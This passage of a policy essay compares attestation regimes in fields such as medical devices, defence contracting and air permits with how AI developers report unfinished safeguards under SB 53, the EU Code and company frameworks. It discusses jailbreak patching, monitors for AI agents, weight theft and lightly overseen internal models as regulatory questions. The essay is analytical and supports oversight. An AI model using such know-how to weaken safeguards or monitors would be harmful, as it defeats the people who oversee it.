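EU law requires the maker to weigh every known and foreseeable risk against the benefit. Ten million vaccinations might prevent 3,000 serious illnesses a year, and 0.18 infections is tiny by comparison. But hospitals could give the same vaccinations with another company's syringe. If the best rival product causes only 50 pricks in 10 million injections, 180 pricks is a poor result, however valuable the vaccine is. The regulation points makers towards this comparison with rival products, because their controls must take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art".

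The nurses bear the risk of a prick, while most of the benefit goes to patients. The regulation allows the manufacturer to weigh that risk against that benefit. ISO observes that people judge a risk partly by whether their exposure to it seems involuntary, but under the standard the manufacturer judges whether the device is fit to sell.

The company must also judge all the residual risks together. Besides the infections and the early retractions, it expects 0.3 serious harms a year from damaged sterile packaging and 0.4 from dose markings that rub off. The total is

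0.18 + 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.40 = 1.08

Each hazard is within its own limit of 0.5, but the total is over 1, so the syringe fails. The company switches to a more durable ink, which halves the harm from worn markings and brings the total down to 0.88. (Adding the harms up treats an infection and a wrong dose as equally bad, which a real company would have to justify.)

Before selling the syringe, the company reviews whether it has carried out its plan and records the result in a report. Its files must link each hazard to its analysis, its controls and the judgement on the remaining risk, according to BSI's *Risk management plans and the new ISO 14971*. An assessor could use those links to find an entry like the Nimrod's H73.

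The regulation requires the company to keep monitoring the device after launch, under a surveillance plan with indicators and threshold values for reassessing the risk. Suppose hospitals report 260 pricks in the first year instead of the expected 180. If pricks happen independently, chance would seldom move the count by more than about 27 either way, so the estimate was probably too low. Perhaps hurried nurses stop pressing before the needle retracts. The total rises only to 0.96 serious harms a year, still under the limit, but one of the controls works less well than the company believed. The company must reassess the risk and, if necessary, change the controls.

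### What the maker declares

The company states in the EU declaration of conformity that the syringe "is in conformity with this Regulation". The declaration gives the device's risk class, identifies any outside body that assessed the device, and includes the signer's name, function and signature. The company issues the declaration under its "sole responsibility" and must keep it up to date.

The company can truthfully sign this declaration while expecting 180 nurses to prick themselves in the coming year. The regulation allows a syringe that can still cause harm, provided the maker has reduced the risks as far as possible, judged the remaining risks acceptable in view of the benefits, and informed users about them. Once the company has done all this, it has no required work outstanding and the declaration is complete. Unlike a defence contractor's enduring exceptions, the declaration requires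 somebody to have decided that the remaining risk is tolerable.

If the hinged cap were not ready until June, the company could not sign the declaration until the cap worked or the company had reduced the risk in some other way. Without the cap, the syringe would cause 360 pricks and 0.36 infections a year, bringing the total to 1.06 serious harms. Unlike a defence contractor's status, the declaration has no conditional version. A national authority can allow a device onto its market before the maker has completed the usual assessment, if this is in the interest of public health or patients, but the authority makes that decision and the maker has to justify the request.

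All of this depends on limits that the company chose. If it had set the overall limit at 2 instead of 1, it could have called the total acceptable with the cap missing and the old ink still in use. It would then have had to defend that limit, and its failure to reduce the risk further, to anyone who checked.

### Who checks

How much checking a device gets depends on its class, which reflects its intended purpose and inherent risks.

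| Class | Example | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| I | Wheelchair | The maker alone |
| I, but sterile, reusable for surgery or with a measuring function | Sterile dressing | The maker, with an outside body checking only that aspect |
| IIa | The syringe with its needle | An outside body checks the maker's quality system and the documents for a sample of devices |
| IIb | Ventilator | The same, with at least one device from each generic group; for most implants, every device |
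| III | Heart valve | An outside body checks the documents for every device |

Makers of devices in the top three classes can choose other routes, such as having the outside body examine a specimen of the device. The EU has also been reducing some checks. In June 2026 it exempted more class IIb implants from a separate review of each device's documents, as reported in BSI's *Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1359 and Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1451* (2026).

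National authorities designate the outside bodies, which are called notified bodies. A maker picks its own and pays its fees, much as AI companies do with their auditors. But it may not apply to two at once for the same assessment, and it must disclose any earlier refusal, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient one. A certificate lasts at most five years. If the maker stops meeting the requirements, the notified body can set a deadline for fixing the problem, and must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate if the maker doesn't comply.

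### Telling users

The regulation requires makers to inform users of "any residual risks". The syringe's maker would have to warn in the instructions that the needle may stay exposed if the nurse does not press the plunger all the way. For implants and class III devices, the maker must also write a public summary of residual risks, side effects and possible alternatives, which the notified body must validate. Under the standard, the maker discloses residual risks only after judging the overall risk acceptable, so a warning cannot replace that judgement.

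Disclosure matters because ISO leaves the decision to use a device in a particular procedure to people other than its maker. Some of those decisions depend on a doctor's knowledge of the patient's health or on the patient's own opinion. A surgeon can decide that an implant with an acceptable risk for most people is wrong for one patient. A nurse has less choice about using a syringe that the hospital bought. The people whom a misused AI model might harm have even less choice, because most of them will never have read its system card or agreed to the risk.

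### Evidence that arrives after approval

Some evidence, such as how an implant performs after ten years in the body, cannot exist when a device goes on sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve the riskiest devices before sale, can therefore approve one on the condition that the maker does further studies. A promised study is closer to an unfinished control than to residual risk, because the maker still has to do it and may finish late.

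*Postmarket Clinical Evidence for High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* tracked studies of high-risk devices that the FDA approved in 2010 and 2011. Eight to ten years after approval, researchers had completed and reported only about a third of the studies. More than 40% were still running, had stopped early or were of unknown status. The count covers all studies begun in the first few years, through 2014, so it omits later studies and may include some that were not conditions of approval. It also does not show whether studies met their due dates.

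Doctors and patients lacked important information about the devices' effectiveness and safety until these studies ended. A large trial found that injections of hyaluronic acid, a gel used to treat arthritic knees, relieved pain no better than a placebo. Investigators halted another study, of a device that diverts blood away from brain aneurysms, because so many patients died or were left dependent on others.

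For medicines, *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* measured how often companies met the due dates for required studies. It examined new drugs approved between 2011 and 2023, about a third of which required studies in children. Companies completed fewer than 25% of these studies by the original due date and fewer than 60% within ten years of approval. Labels took six years to add an approval for children, and eight to reflect a finding that a drug was unsafe for them or didn't work. Trials in children are unusually hard to recruit for, so studies of devices may do better, but the delays are long enough to cast doubt on any system that relies on a promised date.

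*Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act* looked for the noncompliance letters that the FDA can send companies when studies in children are late. The law does not let the agency withdraw a drug's approval because such a study is late. It can withdraw a device's approval if the maker fails to meet a condition, but that would take the treatment away from patients it may be helping, because of an unfinished study that might have supported it. The maker is already selling the device and has little to gain from a trial that could end its sales. A condition that automatically restricted sales for new patients once the trial was overdue would give the maker a reason to finish it, without taking the device away from people who already depend on it.

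The EU may soon rely more on deferred evidence too. Notified bodies can already require follow-up studies when they certify a device. *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026) recounts that the European Commission proposed simplifying the device rules in December 2025, after an evaluation found that they caused unnecessary costs and bottlenecks. According to Mondaq's *The EU Medical Device Shake‑Up*, the reform would let notified bodies certify "breakthrough" devices and devices for rare conditions on less evidence before sale, with compulsory studies afterwards. Patients with no good alternative could gain a great deal from earlier access. The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026. Its members support the reform's aims but insist that it must not lower safety standards for patients, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării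 și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*.

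## Should an accurate but incomplete attestation count as compliance?

The eight cases in the table range from syringes, where the maker cannot declare that a syringe meets the law until every required control works, to the White House accord, which AI companies signed without having to show that any control worked. The table compares all eight on the same five questions. Company accounts and air permits have separate rows because their rules differ.

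| Case | What someone signs or approves | Where gaps appear | Who accepts the remaining risk | When a gap must close | What follows a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind | A risk report (Anthropic) or a safety case (Google DeepMind) | A dated roadmap and risk reports (Anthropic); general remarks (Google DeepMind) | Executives or an internal body | On dates the company can move, or before release if an internal body insists | At Anthropic, an internal investigation |
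| California's SB 53 | Nothing personal; the company publishes a framework and a report on each model | Wherever the company puts them | The company | When its own framework requires | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU Code of Practice | A promise to follow the Code, then a report on each model | Limits of present safeguards and plans for six months | The company | Before release, if the safety argument needs the safeguard | Fines for misleading answers to formal requests |
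| White House accord | A page of commitments | A roadmap that each company writes | Nobody | No date | Nothing under the accord |
| Defence contractors | A statement that the company meets the requirements for its status | A plan of action | Nobody case by case | Serious gaps before the contract, minor ones within 180 days | Up to three times the government's loss, plus penalties |
| Company accounts | A certificate from the chief executive and finance chief | An announced material weakness | Investors, by keeping their shares | No date | Criminal charges if the signer knew |
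| Air permits | A certificate that the contents are true, accurate and complete | A schedule of compliance | Regulators, when they set the limit | On dates in the permit, with the violation still running | Criminal charges if the signer knew |
| Nimrod | Acceptance of the safety case | A hazard log | The ministry's project team | No firm date | Public criticism five years later |
| Medical devices | A declaration that the device meets the law | Nowhere for unfinished controls; residual risks go in the instructions | The maker, with outside checks on riskier devices | Before sale | Possible loss of the certificate, if the device needs one |

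In defence contracting, air pollution and medical devices, someone outside the company sets or enforces the deadline for fixing a gap. Among the AI cases, only the European Code comes close to this, and under it the company itself judges whether its safety argument needs the missing safeguard. Penalties also aren't proportional to the possible harm. A contractor that overstates its computer security can owe far more than a developer that misleads California about a risk of mass casualties.

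### Twelve safeguards, nine of them working

Suppose an AI company plans to release a model on January 1, 2027, and its safety framework lists twelve required safeguards. Nine of them work. A system for patching jailbreaks will be ready on April 1, and a monitor for the AI agents that staff use on June 1. The company hasn't started on the last safeguard, identity checks for customers who want help with laboratory work, so it has no date for them. The company reports all of this accurately.

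| Rules applied to the company | Result on January 1 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Pass | No control has to work by any date |
| Anthropic's policy | Pass | An accurate risk report is enough for most safeguards |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Depends on an internal body | It must find the safety case adequate without the three |
| SB 53 | Depends on the wording | Fail if the framework requires all twelve before release, pass if it only promises to work towards them |
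| EU Code | Depends on the risk | Pass if the risk is acceptable without the three, after a safety margin |
| Company accounts | Sales continue, but the controls are "not effective" | One serious weakness decides the matter |
| Air permits | Conditional pass, and still in breach | All three gaps need dates, and each day of violation counts |
| Defence contracting | Fail | The score is too low |
| Nimrod, as in 2004 | Pass | The ministry accepted a safety case with about 40% of hazards open, against 25% here |
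| Medical devices | Fail | Every required control must work before sale |

The accord is the easiest to satisfy. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed that by December 31 they would form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place. This company could do all of that with its three safeguards unfinished.

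SB 53 looks stricter, but the company could get around it by amending its framework on December 31 to make the three safeguards optional. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) would then give it 30 days to publish the amended version and a justification. The model could therefore be on sale for most of January before the public learned of the change. The ban on misleading statements might apply, though, if the company left the old version online without comment.

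Only defence contracting gives a numerical answer. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Plan of Action and Milestones requirements*, a contractor's score divided by the number of requirements must be at least 0.8. If every safeguard counts equally, the company gets 9/12 = 0.75, one safeguard short. Starting on the identity checks would not help, because a control adds nothing to the score until it works. If the company waited for the patching system, it would have ten working safeguards on April 1, for a score of 0.83. It could then hold conditional status until September 28 if the other two safeguards counted as minor.

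A score like this is easy to manipulate if the company writes the list. If it split each of its nine working safeguards into two, it would score 18 out of 21, or 0.86, and would pass in January with the same three gaps. The Pentagon avoids this problem by holding all its contractors to the same 110 requirements, written by a government agency, whereas AI developers mostly write their own.

### If the gap is the protection of the weights

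A model's weights are the numbers that its developer adjusts in training and that determine how it responds. Somebody who steals them can run the model on other computers, without the developer's filters, monitoring or identity checks. Suppose the developer has finished eleven safeguards and lacks only secure storage for the weights. It has fewer gaps than before, but most of the finished safeguards depend on the missing one.

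Under the defence rules, the company would now fail for a different reason. Missing a control this important would presumably deduct five points, leaving 7/12 = 0.58, and the company could not defer the control even with a higher score. Under the European Code, it would struggle to argue that the risk was acceptable, because that argument depends on users reaching the model through its filters. However, the Code lets companies phase in some security measures as models become more capable, so a weaker model might still pass. Under medical device rules, the company still fails.

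The answer is the same under the accord and SB 53. The accord's controls must cover cybersecurity, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, but the signers set no test for it. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer secures unreleased weights, but sets no minimum level of security. Under the California Legislature's definition, theft of those weights would itself be a critical safety incident only if it led to death or bodily injury.

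Nuclear operators face a tougher rule. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) explains that an operator remains liable for harm that other people cause if its own security was inadequate. The paper argues that AI companies should likewise remain responsible when somebody misuses their systems.

A rule forbidding any release while the weights are unprotected seems natural, but it would have to specify whom they must be protected against. Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, describes a disagreement about this inside the company. Some people believed that its security standard at the time, ASL-3, should stop even skilled technical staff with authorised access from stealing weights. Others thought the standard did not cover sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers the higher aim unrealistic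 in the time available and thinks the company probably met the lower one even without some of the controls it had concentrated on. An attestation that "weight protection is in place" could have been true or false depending on how the reader interpreted the standard.

He also cites a RAND study, which found that adequate security against the best-resourced states is not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. A regulator that demanded it would stop every release, but companies can reasonably build protection against criminal gangs.

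### The case for accepting disclosure

Karnofsky also provides the best argument for treating an honest report as enough. In the United States, nuclear regulators put numbers on a limited set of accidents, those that could damage a reactor's core. Drug regulators look for effects on health measures chosen in advance. An AI developer asked about biological weapons must estimate which kinds of attacker a model could help, with which weapons and by how much, often for models that do not yet exist. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) says it could take decades to settle such questions to the standard of older industries.

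Nobody is likely to halt AI for that long, and leaving it without rules in the meantime would also be dangerous. He therefore wants companies to release rough versions of their safety practices early and improve them, as they do with products. If every early version counted as a breach because it was incomplete, companies would publish less and learn more slowly.

He adds an argument about honesty in his later account of Anthropic. Under the old policy, people understood that the company would have to pause or slow down if a model crossed the next thresholds before much stronger protections were ready, and he saw no plausible way to build those protections within about two years. He writes that there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made unreasonable judgements, but he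 expects honest reporting to be easier when a bad finding does not automatically trigger a severe penalty.

Disclosure can also change what a company does. After Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards, staff were considering a change to the filters, and Karnofsky saw them point out that they would have to explain it in the next update. That gave them a reason to avoid changes that increased risk, without forbidding any particular change.

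His best example of success supports a requirement at least as well as it supports disclosure. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without a policy very much like the old one, which set a standard that many busy departments had to help meet. He attributes this more to a public goal that leaders backed than to the threat of a pause, and he thinks such goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He may be right, but we can't separate the two causes from one company's experience.

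Karnofsky concedes that a company with flexibility to do the right thing also has flexibility to do nothing. Anthropic must publish risk reports and roadmaps, but its policy does not force it to make them good. He hopes that outsiders will compare companies' reports and shame the companies with weaker ones, and admits that the pressure will depend on how worried people are about AI. It also depends on what outsiders can see. If compliance required only disclosure, a company could comply while releasing a model it had already reported to be unacceptably dangerous.

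In his 2024 article, Karnofsky suggested judging companies by how often they revise their frameworks and by "whether they list and eventually resolve key open questions". A company that described the same missing safeguard every year would fail the second test. His argument therefore justifies tolerating unfinished work only if the company sets a date for finishing it.

### The case against

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that disclosure is not enough. In its view, nothing in SB 53 would stop a large company from publishing a framework that amounted to "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks", and a company that did promise something could drop the promise by publishing an updated policy. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project similarly described the law's minimum to Fortune (2026)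 as adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it.

ARI also objects that a company can discover a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on sale and have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. This is slightly too strong, because the company's own framework may contain such a duty, although the company wrote that framework itself. ARI wants a federal law that requires companies to have reasonable protections, has outsiders verify them, lets an agency update the standards, and allows the government to act in an emergency. On verification, it quotes the expert report that Governor Newsom commissioned, which cites the tobacco industry as proof that companies can distort public understanding even when evidence is available.

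One answer is that other law already punishes unreasonable carelessness. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court compared the price of a radio with the value of the lost cargo and found a breach of the duty of care. An AI company whose safeguards matched its own weak framework, or the industry's weak practices, might lose on the same reasoning. SB 53 leaves such claims open because it expressly adds its duties to those under other laws.

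Negligence law is slow, though, and usually requires that someone has been harmed. No company could pay for the worst harms. The United States has capped liability for nuclear accidents since 1957, and Kierans and colleagues observe that the cap does not limit the harm itself.

If a stricter rule barred a developer from releasing anything until all twelve safeguards worked, the developer's staff would have a strong incentive to decide that a weak safeguard worked. The same paper cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, where serious problems persisted despite formal compliance because the system encouraged people to overlook uncomfortable knowledge. ARI asks for reasonable safeguards rather than for every safeguard to be finished, so a regulator would still have to decide which gaps are reasonable and for how long.

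### Separating the report from the performance

A third answer is to judge the duty to report separately from the duty to have the safeguards. The company with nine working safeguards would have complied fully with its duty to report. For the three it lacks, it would either remain in breach or hold a conditional status with an end date, though it could not defer certain gaps.

Air permits already separate the two duties, and defence contractors already have a deadline for closing gaps and a list of requirements that cannot be deferred. For contractors at the highest level, the Code of Federal Regulations lists seven such requirements, including a security operations centre, a cyber incident response team and a plan for supply chain risks. A contractor may postpone some improvements, but it must already be able to detect an attack and respond.

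For AI, a similar list might include protection of the weights against criminals, filters for the most dangerous weapons requests, and a way to restore protection after a universal jailbreak. The invented company would then have to hold its model until April 1. After that, it could release it with the agent monitor and the identity checks still open, provided both had completion dates.

Writing such a list is risky while knowledge is immature. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic's emphasis on protecting model weights, and on limiting how fast data could leave its network, led it to neglect many ordinary security improvements. A legal list could divert effort in the same way at every company. The regulator can reduce this risk by keeping the list short and specifying results instead of techniques. For example, it could require a company to restore protection within a set number of days and let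 the company choose the method.

Cost is another objection, and was the main reason the Department of War suspended outside assessments of defence contractors in July. But a price that drives away a five-person machine shop is trivial to a company that spends billions on training models. There are also so few of these companies that a regulator could examine each one closely.

A deadline may encourage delay, since a company given 180 days will often use all of them. Air pollution law is better designed here, because the mill does not reduce its legal exposure by finishing late. Separating the duty to report honestly from the duty to do the work seems the most defensible of the three answers, because a company keeps a reason to be honest and still has to do the work. The strength of that reason depends on what the company stands to lose by reporting honestly.

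### When disclosure pays

Suppose a company knows about a gap and thinks only about money. Let *C* be the cost of disclosing it, *p* the chance that someone finds it if the company stays silent, *F* the fine for concealing it and *L* all other losses if the concealment comes out. The company discloses when

C < p × (F + L)

Suppose disclosing the missing agent monitor would cost $5 million in lost customers and legal work. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation, and an earlier version of the bill had a cap of $10 million. The table assumes the maximum fine each time.

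| Fine and other losses | Chance of detection | Expected cost of silence | Does the company disclose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million, nothing else | 20% | $0.2 million | No |
| $1 million, nothing else | 100% | $1 million | No |
| $10 million, nothing else | 20% | $2 million | No |
| $10 million, nothing else | 60% | $6 million | Yes |
| 30 violations at $1 million each | 20% | $6 million | Yes |
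| $1 million, plus $40 million in other losses | 20% | $8.2 million | Yes |

A fine for one violation under the present cap would not deter this company, even if detection were certain. Restoring the old cap would matter only if detection became much more likely. How courts count violations could matter more than the cap or the likelihood of detection, since a company that repeats a false claim in thirty documents might owe one fine or thirty.

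Other losses can easily exceed the fine. California is suing OpenAI under older laws and wants the company to give up any profits from the practices the suit challenges, the Associated Press reports. A company that expects such a claim will disclose more than SB 53's cap on fines suggests.

The chance of detection is probably low. SB 53 requires no audits, so the state relies heavily on insiders. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis. A whistleblower also gets no share of the fine, unlike one who reports a defence contractor for fraud.

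Candour also carries legal risk, which belongs in *C*. California's complaint cites research in which OpenAI reported that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. According to CBS News, the Attorney General also noted that the company had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. His office calls the July intrusion "entirely foreseeable", the Los Angeles Times reports, partly because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous. Such warnings help to prove that the company knew of the danger. But the state also complains of OpenAI's lack of transparency, so silence is risky too. Among companies that had to correct their accounts, those that had warned investors generally fared worse than those that had not, which suggests that admitting a problem can hurt a company later.

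The cost of disclosure rises steeply when an admission blocks a release. If the invented company expects $100 million a month in profit from its model, admitting that the patching system is unfinished delays the release by three months and costs it $300 million. With a 20% chance of detection, it would disclose only if it stood to lose more than $1.5 billion by getting caught. With a 90% chance, about $333 million would be enough. These figures illustrate Karnofsky's point about pressure. Auditors should concentrate on the short list of gaps that a company is never allowed to defer, because it has much more reason to hide those than gaps it can defer at a small cost.

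The model leaves out conscience, staff who would resign, and the chance that managers misjudge the odds. It also treats concealment as a single choice, although a company can avoid false statements by saying less. A ban on misleading claims may make executives more guarded in interviews and blog posts, where they don't have to discuss catastrophic risk. This is a reason to specify what a report must contain.

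### Risk while the gap stays open

A deadline limits how much risk builds up before a safeguard works. For small risks,

interim risk ≈ monthly risk × months open

Here the monthly risk is the extra chance, each month, of a serious incident because the safeguard is missing. The figures below are invented.

| Unfinished safeguard | Monthly risk | Months open | Interim risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching system | 0.3% | 3 | 0.9% |
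| Agent monitor | 0.2% | 5 | 1.0% |
| Identity checks, with a 180-day limit | 0.05% | 6 | 0.3% |
| Identity checks, still missing after two years | 0.05% | 24 | 1.2% |

With the limit, the three gaps together add about 2.2%, if they cause incidents independently. The missing identity checks add the least risk of the three in any month. But without a date for fixing them, their cumulative risk exceeds that of the agent monitor gap after 20 months and continues to grow. A company that ranks its gaps by severity alone will tend to leave such gaps at the bottom of the list for years.

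A single 180-day limit fits these safeguards badly. If a regulator would tolerate an interim risk of 0.5% from each gap, it could divide that figure by the gap's monthly risk to set a deadline. The patching system would get less than two months, the monitor two and a half, and the identity checks ten. The defence rules approximate this by allowing no delay for serious gaps and 180 days for minor ones. Regulators could apply the same principle with a few more tiers, even if they trusted only the ranking of the risks and not the percentages.

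The 180-day limit is also long compared with the time between model releases. In 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. A gap reported in February could have stayed open until about the beginning of August, after OpenAI had released GPT-5.6.

This would matter less if the clock kept running. But suppose each new model started a new 180 days, and the company released one every four months. Over three models it could leave the agent monitor unfinished for 4 + 4 + 6 = 14 months without missing a deadline. The interim risk would be 2.8% instead of 1.2%. If each model were also twice as dangerous as the last without the monitor, it would be

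4 × 0.2% + 4 × 0.4% + 6 × 0.8% = 7.2%

The deadline should therefore apply to the safeguard and carry over from one model to the next. Defence contractors rarely face this problem because their conditional status applies to an information system, which usually lasts for years.

The formula works poorly for stolen weights. Suppose the chance of theft is 0.2% a month and the company fixes its storage after five months. By then, there is about a 1% chance that someone has stolen the weights. Even after the fix, a thief can use the copy for as long as it remains useful, whereas a jailbreak stops working once the company patches it. This difference is a better reason for refusing to defer weight protection than the monthly risk alone.

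### Where the comparison with other fields is weak

A legal list of required controls could soon require the wrong things, because AI models and their safeguards change faster than scrubbers or syringes, and a control that matters for one model may be useless for the next. Frequent reports and outside approval of substitutes would solve much of this problem. Company accounts also change constantly, so regulators require new certificates every quarter. Defence contractors can replace a required control with another if the Pentagon agrees that it is equally effective.

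Measurement is a harder problem. A mill's instruments show whether its boiler exceeds the limit, but an AI company can go a long time without being able to show either that a safeguard is necessary or that it can do without one. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, even after considerable effort that included a large randomised trial.

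Weak measurement also undermines the count of safeguards. If each verdict of "working" has a 90% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all nine of the company's working safeguards really work is

0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39

So there is a 61% chance that at least one of them has failed without anyone knowing. That failure could be worse than any of the three gaps the company disclosed. If regulators enforced a performance duty on such evidence, they would sometimes punish a company with good safeguards and clear one with bad safeguards. They can ask for better tests before they demand particular results, but in the meantime they would have to accept rough standards, as medical device regulators do when manufacturers estimate probabilities on a five-point scale.

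The risk of harm to outsiders is a reason for stricter rules, because disclosure protects people who can act on it. An investor who reads about a weakness can sell the shares, and the Pentagon can refuse the contract, but most people whom a biological attack or a stolen model might harm are not customers and have no such decision to make. Some harm could also come from models that a company uses only internally, before it has published anything about them. Kierans and colleagues warn that such models may operate with wide permissions and little human oversight, out of regulators' sight.

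In this respect an AI developer is more like the paper mill than the listed company. The mill's neighbours never agreed to breathe its sulphur dioxide, but they can at least sue it themselves. People put at risk by an AI company's unfinished safeguards have no such right under SB 53, because only the Attorney General can sue for its penalties.
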